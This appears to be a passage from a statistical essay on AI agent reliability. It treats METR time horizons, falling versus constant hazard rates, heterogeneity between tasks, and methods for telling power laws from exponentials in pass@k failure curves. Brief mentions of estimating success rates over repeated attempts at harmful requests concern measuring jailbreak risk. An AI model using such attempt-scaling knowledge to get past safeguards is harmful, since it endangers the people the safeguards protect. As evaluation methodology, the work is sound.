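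How much agents gain from repairing mistakes therefore depends on whether the task makes those mistakes visible. Mittal's agents rarely recovered, but a wrong account balance looks just like a right one, whereas a program that crashes produces an error message. METR describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems, so success on such tasks depends largely on finding and repairing faults.

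### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Longer tasks may also be harder because they are more likely to contain one very hard part. Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, turns this idea into a model with no accumulation of errors at all. Give a task n_T random numbers, in proportion to its length, and give the agent n_M random numbers, depending on its ability. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. All n_M + n_T numbers are equally likely to be the highest, so

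p = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

This is exactly a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the form METR fits. The time horizon is the length at which n_T = n_M.

Hilton's model also predicts that the slope, measured as the logistic coefficient with natural logarithms, is 1 for every agent. Only ability then varies between agents, so Hilton's curve is as simple as Ord's. When Hilton ran METR's code, the coefficients for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1. Errors in the human times would flatten the curves, which could explain why most coefficients were below 1.

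The two models give similar results for tasks shorter than the horizon and very different ones for longer tasks:

| Task length, as a multiple of the horizon | Constant hazard rate | Hilton's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

If success depends on a task's single hardest part, as in Hilton's model, the success rate on long tasks is close to n_M/n_T, a power law in task length with an exponent of 1. If errors accumulate instead, the success rate falls exponentially with task length.

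Ord replied that it would be more natural to make the agent pass a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, but wasn't sure what curve would result. If the difficulty of each subtask is independent of the others, the curve is still exponential. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the average success rate over tasks with n subtasks is m^n, where m is the average success rate on one subtask. Varying difficulty makes the curve depart from an exponential only if hard subtasks tend to occur in the same tasks.

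*Beyond pass@1* has some evidence that longer tasks may be harder from the start. With a constant hazard rate, an agent's chance of failing the first subtask shouldn't depend on how much work comes afterwards. But the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing any subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest, and for DeepSeek V3 it rose from 2% to 11%. This comparison assumes that first subtasks are about the same length in short and long tasks.

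Hilton accepts that neither model is complete, since Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors and Hilton's leaves out failures on the easier parts. A good fit to Hilton's curve also wouldn't rule out constant hazard rates. If each task had its own constant rate, and those rates were exponentially distributed across tasks, the average would follow exactly the same curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises the same problem with the Weibull fits that later persuaded Ord that hazard rates fall during a task.

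## Falling failure rates or unequal tasks

METR's agents succeed more often on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would allow. One possible reason is that the hazard rate falls while an agent works on a task. The Weibull curve from survival analysis allows for this:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), with hazard rate h(t) = (κ/s) · (t/s)^(κ−1).

Here s sets the time scale and κ is the Weibull shape parameter. If κ = 1, the hazard rate is constant at 1/s and the curve is exponential. If κ = 0.6, the rate drops by 24% each time t doubles, and if κ = 2, it doubles each time t doubles.

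### The case for falling rates

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives Hamilton's estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord knew that an extra parameter nearly always improves a curve's fit, so a better fit alone would not have been enough. Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

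The change matters most far from the 50% horizon, as these figures for three values of κ show:

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/70 | 1/1,200 | 1/93,000 |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, lowering κ from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 35 minutes to two minutes. But Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and gives an example in which the logistic curve's 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain with either curve.

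Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would explain this perfectly, but the model's fitted κ was similar to those of the other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise because there is little data for any one model.

### Why the average rate falls

METR's results record whether an agent succeeded or failed at a task of a certain length, but not when in the task it went wrong. The curve comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones, so a falling hazard rate is an inference from differences between tasks.

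Suppose half the tasks of every length have a constant hazard rate of 1 per hour and the other half have a constant rate of 0.1 per hour.

| Time into the task | Runs still on course, high-rate tasks | Runs still on course, low-rate tasks | Average hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 37% | 90% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 14% | 82% | 0.23 |
| 5 hours | 0.7% | 61% | 0.11 |

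The average failure rate falls by four-fifths because runs on high-rate tasks fail early, and almost all the runs left after five hours are on low-rate tasks. In this example, agents complete 64% of one-hour tasks and 31% of five-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has κ = 0.60, about where the AI models cluster.

The same averaging turns exponentials into power laws over repeated attempts, where the problems left unsolved are the hard ones. Here task length replaces the number of attempts, and as it increases, the tasks that have not yet failed are the ones with low failure rates.

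The agreement between models, which convinced Ord, doesn't help rule this out. All the models attempted largely the same tasks, so a wide spread of difficulty would lower κ for all of them. If a better model's hazard rate is lower by the same factor on every task, its curve moves to longer tasks and keeps its shape. That would also explain Ord's observation that κ hardly changed as models improved.

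The comparison with people has a similar weakness. A single agent produces all of a model's runs, but the human results come from many professionals with different skills. More variation in skill gives a lower κ, so the human value of 0.37 isn't good evidence that people become less likely to fail as they work, or that they correct their mistakes better than models do.

Ord had seen this problem earlier, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out. In a footnote to the 2025 paper on the constant hazard rate, Ord wrote that averaging exponentials with different rates would make the overall rate appear to decline.

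Records of what happens within a run can mislead in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 edited code through a tool called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A failed edit may make later edits more likely to fail, or failed edits may be more common on hard tasks. The paper also discusses attempts to predict from the early part of a run whether it will fail. The reported accuracy was based almost entirely on comparisons between runs of different tasks in the pooled data. Between runs of the same task, early predictions were hardly better than chance, so the predictors had mostly learned to recognise hard tasks.

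### Precedents in engineering and demography

*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, a reprint of a 1963 paper) examines air conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled failure times seemed to show a falling failure rate. But when Proschan analysed each aircraft separately, the times followed an exponential distribution, with a different constant failure rate for each aircraft. The discrepancy follows from a theorem. If no member of a group has a rising failure rate, the group can't have one either, and if the members have constant but unequal rates, the group's rate falls.

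Proschan could check this because each aircraft's system failed repeatedly, which gave him a separate distribution for each aircraft. METR's data are more limited because each task has several runs but only one fixed length.

Demographers face a harder version of this problem because a person dies only once. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) models each person as having a fixed "frailty" that multiplies their risk of death at every age. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are increasingly robust. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that methods that ignore these differences underestimate how quickly individuals age.

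Vaupel (2002), in *Life Expectancy at Current Rates vs. Current Conditions*, restates the model in one line. If frailty follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance σ², then

population hazard = (hazard of a person with frailty 1) · (share still alive)^(σ²).

When the individual hazard λ is constant and σ² = 1, the population's hazard has halved by the time half its members have died. Solving the equation gives a surviving share of 1/(1 + λt), which is Hilton's curve for AI agents.

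Unequal frailty can hide a rising hazard as well as a constant one. Suppose a typical task's hazard rate is 0.5t per hour, which rises steadily, and σ² is again 1. The average rate climbs to 0.5 per hour after two hours, then falls to 0.24 after eight. Someone who looked only at the later part of that curve would conclude that agents grow more reliable as they go, even though they are becoming less reliable on every task.

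*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples of this kind. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, and ex-smokers are less likely to relapse the longer they have gone without smoking. Both patterns could arise from a mixture of reformed and incorrigible people whose individual risks never change. Vaupel and Yashin warn that assuming each person's risk follows the population's pattern can lead to bad policy when an intervention works on individuals. For example, if each ex-prisoner's risk fell over time, that would favour concentrating support in the first months after release, while a mixture would favour finding the people at high risk.

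### What the success curve can rule out

Ruiqi Zhao, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out exactly how much the curve of success against task length can reveal. METR's logistic fit is the same as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the fit when it uses natural logarithms. If β is 1 or less, this curve is exactly a mixture of exponentials, so every task could have its own constant hazard rate. The same is true of any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. All of Hamilton's fits meet that condition.

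The proof uses Bernstein's classical theorem that a curve starting at 1 is a mixture of decaying exponentials if and only if it is positive and its successive derivatives alternate in sign forever. This means the curve falls, the fall slows, the slowing weakens, and so on. Both families of curves have this property when the shape parameter is at most 1. When β is above 1, the hazard rate of the logistic curve rises at first, which cannot happen with a mixture of constant rates.

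Zhao then lets the hazard rate change within tasks. Each task has the single-run success rate

p = e^(−Z · (t/s)^κ),

where Z is the task's own difficulty multiplier, with the same distribution at every length, and κ now describes a single task. A fitted curve puts only a lower limit on this within-task κ. A logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task κ of β or more, and a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task κ of 0.6 or more. Variation between tasks can only make the averaged curve flatter than the individual ones. To get the same curve from a smaller within-task κ, the average of Z would have to be zero, which would mean that agents never fail.

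A fitted κ of 0.6 could therefore come from equally difficult tasks with falling failure rates, from moderately unequal tasks with constant rates, or from very unequal tasks with rising rates. Testing more tasks would give a more precise estimate of the average curve but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate, and the Weibull fit still gave κ = 0.53.

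In the logistic curve, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, and constant failure rates that differ between tasks are possible when this ratio is a quarter or less. In METR's published horizons, the ratio was 0.18 for GPT-5 and almost exactly a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord's single constant rate was therefore too simple for the whole set of tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate.

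### How a second run helps

Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the average curve lacks. If a task has a constant hazard rate λ, one run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task with the same rate and twice the length. Averaged over tasks with constant rates, two runs of a one-hour task therefore both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, as long as short and long tasks have the same spread of rates.

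In the earlier example with two kinds of task, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 48% of the time, and so does a single run of a two-hour task. A set of equally difficult tasks whose hazard rate falls with κ = 0.60 has the same success rates as that example at one hour and at five hours. But in this set, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed only 40% of the time, while a single run of a two-hour task succeeds 50% of the time.

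For other values of the shape parameter κ, two runs at length t both succeed as often as one run at length 2^(1/κ) · t. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a four-hour task if κ = 0.5, or of a task of about 1.4 hours if κ = 2. If each step along the axis doubles the task length, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted 1/κ steps toward shorter tasks. A shift of more than one step suggests that failure rates fall during a task, and a smaller shift suggests that they rise.

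Zhao also proves a version without the Weibull formula. If a task's average hazard rate from the start to time t never rises as t grows, the shift must be at least one step at every length. A shift of less than one step is therefore evidence against both constant and falling rates, though it doesn't show that the rate rises throughout.

The shift is smaller when runs of the same task agree more often. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, all the runs succeeded or all failed for 83% of the pairings of an AI system with a task. If success depended only on the system and how long the task takes a human, with runs otherwise independent, the figure would be about 60%. Six runs all agree only 3% of the time when the chance of success is 50%, and 53% of the time when it is 90%, so on most tasks the chance must have been close to 0% or 100%.

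Nguyen and Fithian account for this agreement in their main model by adding a correlation between runs of the same task by the same system. Several matching results from one task therefore count for less than the same number of results from different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't examine whether hazard rates change within tasks.

Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. According to Zhao, the single-run horizon was on average 2.33 times this length in one release of METR's data and 2.39 times in another. Constant hazard rates would make the ratio four. In the Weibull model the ratio is 4^(1/κ), so these averages correspond to a within-task κ of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría presented the ratio as a gap in reliability and drew no conclusion about hazard rates.

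### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao estimated the shift for individual models from two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and the other with 228. They have 155 tasks in common, so the second is not an independent replication. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit a logistic curve to each task's share of successful runs, to get the single-run curve.
2. For each task, compute the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If c of n runs succeeded, this is c(c − 1)/[n(n − 1)], so four successes in six runs give 40%.
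3. Keep the slope of the first curve and find how far it has to move to match these pair rates. The distance, in doublings of task length, is the estimate of 1/κ.

Zhao repeated the analysis with different choices of tasks, weights and runs. In the main comparisons, none of the more than 600 intervals for 1/κ lay entirely above 1, so there is no sign of falling rates within tasks. Because the intervals share much of their data and many are wide, Zhao treats the result as a failure to detect falling rates, which is weaker than evidence against them.

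Some evidence suggests that failure rates rise for the strongest models. The next table gives estimates of 1/κ, with 95% intervals, for models whose 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes. The estimates use only pairs of runs that started in different batches, because runs launched together might share technical problems.

| Model | 170-task release | 228-task release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | no estimate |
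| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | no estimate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | no estimate |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | no estimate | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no estimate | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |
| Claude 4 Opus | no estimate | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |

All five intervals from the first release and three of the five from the second are below 1. Each interval applies to one model and is not corrected for testing several. In simulations, Zhao's 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 95% of the time, so they may be slightly too narrow.

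Taken literally, the first estimate for GPT-5 means that κ is about 3.3 and that the hazard rate is five times as high two hours into a task as after one hour. A rise this steep within a single run is hard to believe, which is a reason to look for other causes of the small shifts.

The source of the human times is one possible explanation. METR measured how long people took on most of the 228 tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian report that it used an expert's estimate for 29% of them because it had no valid measurement. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured times, none of the ten strongest models in the second release had an interval below 1, compared with nine of ten when all tasks and all pairs of runs were included. In the first release, the count fell from five of five to three of five.

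Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models in the second release, the median 1/κ was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only, although fewer models had enough data for the last figure. Because both subsets gave a higher median than the full set, some of the apparent rise may come from combining two kinds of task with different success curves. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but could establish neither.

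The single-run curves also changed between releases. In the first release, GPT-5's β was 1.11, which would rule out constant rates even without repeated runs. In the second it was 0.79, which is consistent with constant rates. Zhao gives no uncertainty intervals for β, so the 1.11 estimate is weak evidence.

### What the estimates assume

The most important assumption is that a short task behaves like the start of a long one. If it is true, the success rate on one-hour tasks shows what share of runs of a two-hour task are still on course halfway through. This can't be tested with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length.

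Without that assumption, a within-task κ above 1 means only that, for tasks with the same multiplier Z, the risk of failure grows more than proportionally with human time. Errors might build up during a run, or a two-hour task might be more than twice as hard for the agent as a one-hour task from the outset, perhaps because it needs knowledge or planning that the shorter task doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems stays about the same for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which also suggests that human time is an uneven measure of how much can go wrong.

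Zhao analyses how the other assumptions could fail:

| Assumption | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same task are independent, with the same p | Positively correlated runs agree too often, which makes hazard rates seem to rise |
| The spread of difficulty multipliers is the same at every length | If long tasks are harder minute for minute, rates seem to rise |
| Reruns, scheduling and the exclusion of crashed runs don't select tasks or results in a way that distorts the comparison | The error can go either way. In two examples with a true 1/κ of 1, the estimate is 1.14 and 1.73 |
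| Changes in the mix of task types with length don't distort the curves | The error can go either way. In two examples with a true 1/κ of 0.5, the estimate is 0.32 and 0.70 |
| Human times are accurate | Random error around the true time makes 1/κ too large, which hides rising rates |
| The single-run curve is logistic | The estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount |

Comparing runs from different batches deals with only part of the first problem, because it removes the effect of a fault that hits one batch but not of anything that several batches share. Zhao also tested whether runs in the same batch agreed more often than runs in different batches. For the strongest models in the first release, the interval for the extra correlation ran from −0.43 to 0.82, so the test was almost uninformative. A leftover correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the model, would be enough to bring those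 models' estimates back to a constant hazard rate, but that would be a large correlation between runs that already share a task.

When Zhao dropped the assumption of a logistic curve and required only that success rates fall as tasks get longer, every interval included 1 and was too wide to be useful. As a further check, the chance that three runs all succeed gives a second estimate of the same shift. The two estimates differed significantly for one of the ten strongest models in the second release and for none of the five in the first. The formula therefore describes the agreement between runs reasonably well, whatever causes it.

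A real rise in the hazard rate would not be surprising. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a model in which an agent first makes an error, then either recovers from it or fails. Since a run starts without errors, it can't fail immediately. Suppose that at each step, a clean run has a 2% chance of an error, while a run with an error has a 20% chance of recovering and a 5% chance of failing. The hazard rate climbs from zero to about 0.4% per step within a dozen steps, then stays there. Halving the chance of recovery raises that plateau to about 0.6%. Because the rate is nearly constant after the early rise, this mechanism couldn't by itself produce a κ of 3 over several hours.

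### Running one task at several lengths

If a task is drawn at random from the same mixture of tasks, falling failure rates and unequal tasks give the same forecast. Under either explanation, an agent that has not failed after five hours will probably get through the sixth, either because its failure rate has fallen during the task or because the task has turned out to be an easy one.

The forecasts differ for a task that a developer already knows. Suppose an agent completes a particular five-hour job in half of repeated runs, and the developer wants to extend the job to ten hours of the same kind of work. The chance of success is 35% if the within-task κ is 0.6, 25% if it is 1 and 6% if it is 2. The remedies also differ. If failures are concentrated in a minority of tasks, a developer can identify them with a few trial runs and keep people in charge of them. If failures are most likely early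 in every task, checking the agent's early work will help, but screening tasks won't.

Pranay Mahendrakar argued in an October 2026 preprint that constant hazard rates, steps that get less reliable, and the logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. Zhao, who describes the argument, notes that Mahendrakar also says informally that the average curve can't rule out rising hazard rates within tasks. According to the preprint's title, which account is right barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish the distribution of success rates across tasks, based on repeated attempts, and not just the average for each task length.

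Publishing those distributions would not show whether a short task resembles the start of a long one. To test this, Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly. If an agent completes the first hour of a task 70% of the time, a constant rate predicts that it will complete the first two hours 49% of the time. The prediction is 58% if κ is 0.6 and 24% if κ is 2. For a single task, 100 runs at each length would usually distinguish 24% from 49%, but distinguishing 58% from 49% would take several hundred more runs or results from many tasks. Researchers could also deliberately insert errors into some of the runs to measure how much a mistake raises the risk of failure when the task stays the same.

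## Telling a power law from an exponential with limited data

Different explanations can fit the same success curve on long tasks, and repeated runs help to separate them. Failure curves over repeated attempts pose a similar problem, because a power law and a curve that later turns exponential can look alike over the range that an evaluator can feasibly test.

### Why a straight line proves little

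If the fraction of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is (1 + k)^(−0.5) · e^(−0.001k), a straight line with a slope of −0.52 on log-log axes fits the curve between 10 and 100 attempts with an R² of 0.999. Extending that line to 10,000 attempts gives a prediction that 0.8% of tasks will remain unsolved, but the true fraction is about one in 2.2 million.

The error can also go the other way. Kazdan and colleagues point out that a failure rate may be the sum of two power laws, in which the steeper one dominates at small k. The curve 0.95 · k^(−0.7) + 0.05 · k^(−0.1) has the same average slope of 0.52 between 10 and 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, 2.1% of tasks remain unsolved, more than three times as many as a straight line extended from that range on a log-log plot would predict.

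Clauset and colleagues found that distributions can also be hard to tell apart on a plot. They drew 100 numbers from each of a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They warn against relying on R² too, because it is nearly always high whatever the true distribution is.

The points on a pass@k curve are also correlated because they reuse the same attempts. If the true curve is (1 + k)^(−0.5), the shares of tasks unsolved after 50 and after 100 attempts have a correlation of 0.82, and the standard counting formula raises it further. Ordinary line-fitting treats the points as independent, so its error estimate for the slope is much too small.

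### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish the power law (1 + k)^(−0.5) from the same curve multiplied by e^(−0.001k). The power law arises if −ln(1 − p), which is close to p for hard tasks, follows a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and scale 1. Adding 0.001 to −ln(1 − p) for every task gives the second curve. The only difference between the two populations is therefore that no task in the second has a single-attempt success rate below about 0.1%.

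With 400 tasks and 100 attempts at each, the power law leaves 9.95% of tasks unsolved and the curve with a floor leaves 9.0%, or about 40 tasks and 36. If f is the failure rate, its standard error over P tasks is

√[f(1 − f)/P],

which is 1.5 percentage points here. The gap between the curves is less than one point, so this experiment can't separate them. At 10,000 attempts, they differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

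The last column of this table shows how many tasks make the gap equal to two standard errors.

| Attempts (k) | Power law | With a 0.1% floor | Tasks required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% | 29.9% | 94,000 |
| 100 | 9.95% | 9.0% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 310 |
| 2,500 | 2.0% | 0.16% | 230 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.00005% | 400 |

Even if the gap is two standard errors, a test at the usual 5% level would miss it about half the time. To detect the gap 80% of the time at 100 attempts, the evaluator would need nearly 8,000 tasks.

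The required number of tasks rises again at 10,000 attempts because so few tasks remain unsolved. With 400 tasks, the power law predicts that four will remain unsolved, but even if it is correct, none will remain about 2% of the time. The most informative number of attempts, k, is two or three times 1/p, where p is the suspected floor on the success rate per attempt.

### When to add tasks and when to add attempts

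In this example, raising the limit on attempts per task requires fewer total attempts than adding tasks. If the evaluator stops working on a task at its first success, testing 4,000 tasks up to 100 times each takes about 74,000 attempts, while testing 310 tasks up to 1,000 times each takes about 19,000.

With n attempts per task, the success counts can be used to estimate the failure rate after k attempts only up to k = n. For larger k, even an unlimited number of tasks would only put bounds on the failure rate. If 10% of tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts, the share unsolved after 10,000 could be anything from one in 10^100, if all tasks are equally hard, to 10%, if the remaining ones are impossible.

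More tasks help when the differences between tasks cause most of the error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* works out the variance of the pass@k estimate for a single task, which shrinks as attempts accumulate. But an evaluator who wants the curve for a whole population of tasks also has to allow for the luck of which tasks are in the sample. Even with unlimited attempts at each of P tasks, the variance of the failure rate is

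[f(2k) − f(k)²]/P,

because the square of (1 − p)^k is (1 − p)^(2k). For the power law above, with 400 tasks and k = 100, this gives a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 when each task gets 100 attempts. Unlimited attempts would therefore remove less than a fifth of the error.

More attempts also stop helping to distinguish a power law from an exponential once the few hardest tasks in a finite set dominate the curve. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the curve for random subsets of the tasks.

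### A procedure in five steps

1. Plot the local exponent, [ln f(k) − ln f(2k)]/ln 2, for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on. To get error bars, redraw whole tasks at random with replacement and repeat the calculation, which keeps the attempts at each task together.
2. Fit several candidate distributions of p to the success counts by maximum likelihood, including the tasks with no successes.
3. Compare the candidates with a likelihood ratio, AIC or BIC.
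4. Use each candidate to predict the failure rate at a larger k, then run the extra attempts.
5. Simulate data from each candidate with the same numbers of tasks and attempts, and count how often the earlier steps identify the right one.

A local exponent that levels off suggests a power law, while one that keeps rising suggests a floor or a log-normal spread of p. If it falls towards zero, the curve probably has a plateau. The plot helps identify candidates but rarely shows which one is correct. In the worked comparison, the exponent between 50 and 100 attempts is 0.49 for the power law and 0.57 with the floor, a difference smaller than the exponent's standard error of 0.12 with 400 tasks.

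### Fitting the success counts

The simplest candidate is the Beta distribution, which Kazdan et al. and Feng et al. both fit directly to the counts. In simulations with 159 harmful requests, Feng et al. found that ten attempts per request gave much better estimates of the Beta parameters than five, and that 50 were nearly as good as 1,000. The variance of the estimates also fell in inverse proportion to the number of requests. When success rates follow a Beta distribution, as they did in these simulations, it therefore seems better to add requests once each has had about 50 attempts. With real data, the extra attempts would show whether the success rates follow a Beta distribution.

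Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow more varied shapes by mixing up to four Beta distributions. They tested this on 104 model-benchmark pairs, each with 80 recorded attempts per task. Using five of those attempts per task, they estimated two quantities for k = 60: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. The average error was 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 science questions, and 4.8 and 6.6 points on two collections of mathematics benchmarks with 30 to 53 problems each. Treating each task's observed success rate as its true p gave errors of 13 to 15 points.

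The number of tasks also limits how precise such a forecast can be. Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide with five attempts at each of 30 competition problems. All the intervals for 20 models contained the value calculated from 80 attempts, but this is an easy test because the intervals allow for a different draw of problems, while the 80-attempt values come from the same 30. When there were at least k attempts per task, the ordinary counting formula was more accurate than the mixture.

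### Comparing the fitted curves

The power law in the worked comparison is a special case of the curve with a floor, where the floor is zero, which makes the two models nested. The larger model always fits at least as well, so the test must check whether it improves the fit by more than chance would. Normally, if the simpler model is true, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

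The usual 5% threshold is too strict when testing for a floor, because a floor can't be negative. If there is no floor, chance would push the best estimate below zero about half the time. In those cases the fit stops at zero and is no better than the fit without a floor. The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71, and the usual p-value should be halved. The same correction applies when testing whether any tasks are impossible, since their share can't be negative either. It doesn't apply when testing for an extra component in a mixture, where simulation is safer, because that component's shape has no meaning when its weight is zero.

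Even with the right threshold, a test with 400 tasks and 100 attempts would detect the 0.1% floor only about one time in six, so a statistically insignificant result would be weak evidence that the curve is a pure power law.

AIC and BIC penalise extra parameters instead. With m parameters, P tasks and a maximum likelihood L,

AIC = 2m − 2 ln L and BIC = m ln P − 2 ln L,

and the lower value wins. For 400 tasks, one extra parameter has to raise ln L by 1 to pay for itself under AIC and by 3 under BIC. P should be the number of tasks, not the total number of attempts, because a hundred attempts at one task reveal the difficulty of only that task.

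Some rivals are not nested, such as a Beta and a log-normal distribution of p. For these, Clauset and colleagues recommend a test by Vuong. Let d be the difference between the two log-likelihoods for one task, and s the standard deviation of d across tasks. Then

z = (sum of d over all tasks)/(s√P)

is usually between −2 and 2 if neither model is really better, and the evaluator should then leave the matter undecided. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, choosing the model with the higher likelihood often gave the wrong answer for samples of moderate size. Leaving unclear cases undecided reduced wrong answers to a few in a thousand.

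### Predicting a larger k

The evaluator can test at larger k with fewer attempts by running the extra ones only on tasks that are still unsolved. In the worked comparison, about 40 of the 400 tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts each. Making up to 900 more attempts at each of these would add at most about 36,000 attempts, slightly fewer than in the first stage. The power law predicts that about 13 tasks will still be unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the curve with a floor predicts about five. If both curves were known exactly, a test on this count would detect the floor about four times in five. Estimating b from the first stage lowers that rate somewhat.

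A simulation before the second stage can show whether that stage is worth running. Clauset and colleagues recommend using at least 1/(4ε²) simulated data sets to get a p-value to within ε, which is 2,500 for an accuracy of 0.01. Each simulated data set needs its own fit, because comparing all of them with the curve fitted to the real data would make the real data look closer to the model than they are.

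### What a run of failures can rule out

If n independent attempts at a task all fail, the largest success probability per attempt, p, compatible with this at the 95% level solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the bound is roughly 3/n. After 100 failures, p could be as high as 3%, and at that rate there would be a 95% chance of solving the task within the next 100 attempts.

The bound holds for one task chosen in advance. A bound that covers 400 tasks at once with 95% confidence is about 9/n. A developer who sends 1,000 different random queries once each and sees no harmful answer can conclude that the average p is below about 0.3%, but learns little about the most dangerous query.

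The same reasoning can refute a floor on p. If every task had p of at least 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 400 tasks would be unsolved after 9,000 attempts would be only 5%. A single task that remains unsolved after more attempts than that is therefore strong evidence against such a floor.

### Lessons from 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied similar steps to 24 data sets that other researchers had suggested follow power laws. For each one, they estimated where the power law begins, checked whether it was plausible, and compared it with other distributions. Seven data sets failed the plausibility check, including earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other 17 passed, but the power law was truly convincing for only one of them, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

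Passing the plausibility check was often weak evidence for a power law, because other distributions fitted too. The exponential was usually easy to rule out, but the log-normal fitted significantly worse than the power law in only one of the 24 cases. For nearly a dozen data sets, a power law that eventually turns exponential fitted clearly better than a pure one. These included solar flares, even though they had passed the check with a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible.

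Their comparison with the eventually exponential curve uses the ordinary chi-squared threshold, although the rate of decay can't be negative. Correcting for this halves the p-value for word frequencies from 0.18 to 0.09, just below their cutoff of 0.1, so even the one convincing power law becomes less certain. However, the standard theory is unreliable here even with this correction, because a power law with an exponent below 3 has infinite variance.

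Their methods apply fairly directly to failure curves, because the failure rate after k attempts is the share of tasks whose first success comes after attempt k. If the evaluator records the attempt T at which each task first succeeds, the values of T are independent draws from a distribution whose tail is the failure curve. The only complication is that for unsolved tasks, the evaluator knows just that T is larger than n.

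Suppose the power law holds from attempt k₀ onwards. Of the tasks still unsolved at k₀, let D be the number solved by attempt n and U the number that remain unsolved. Treating k as continuous, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

b = D / [sum of ln(T/k₀) over the D solved tasks + U · ln(n/k₀)],

with a standard error of about b/√D. For the power law in the worked comparison, with 400 tasks, k₀ = 10 and n = 100, D is about 81 and the error is 11% of b. Leaving out the unsolved tasks would raise the estimate from about 0.48 to 1.06, which shows how badly it can go wrong to discard the tasks with no successes.

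Choosing k₀ is the hardest step to apply to AI evaluations. Clauset and colleagues choose the starting point that minimizes the distance between the data and the fitted power law, and they found that this method needs about 1,000 observations in the tail to work well. An evaluation with a few hundred tasks has far fewer, so evaluators should report b for several values of k₀.

### Growth in METR's time horizons

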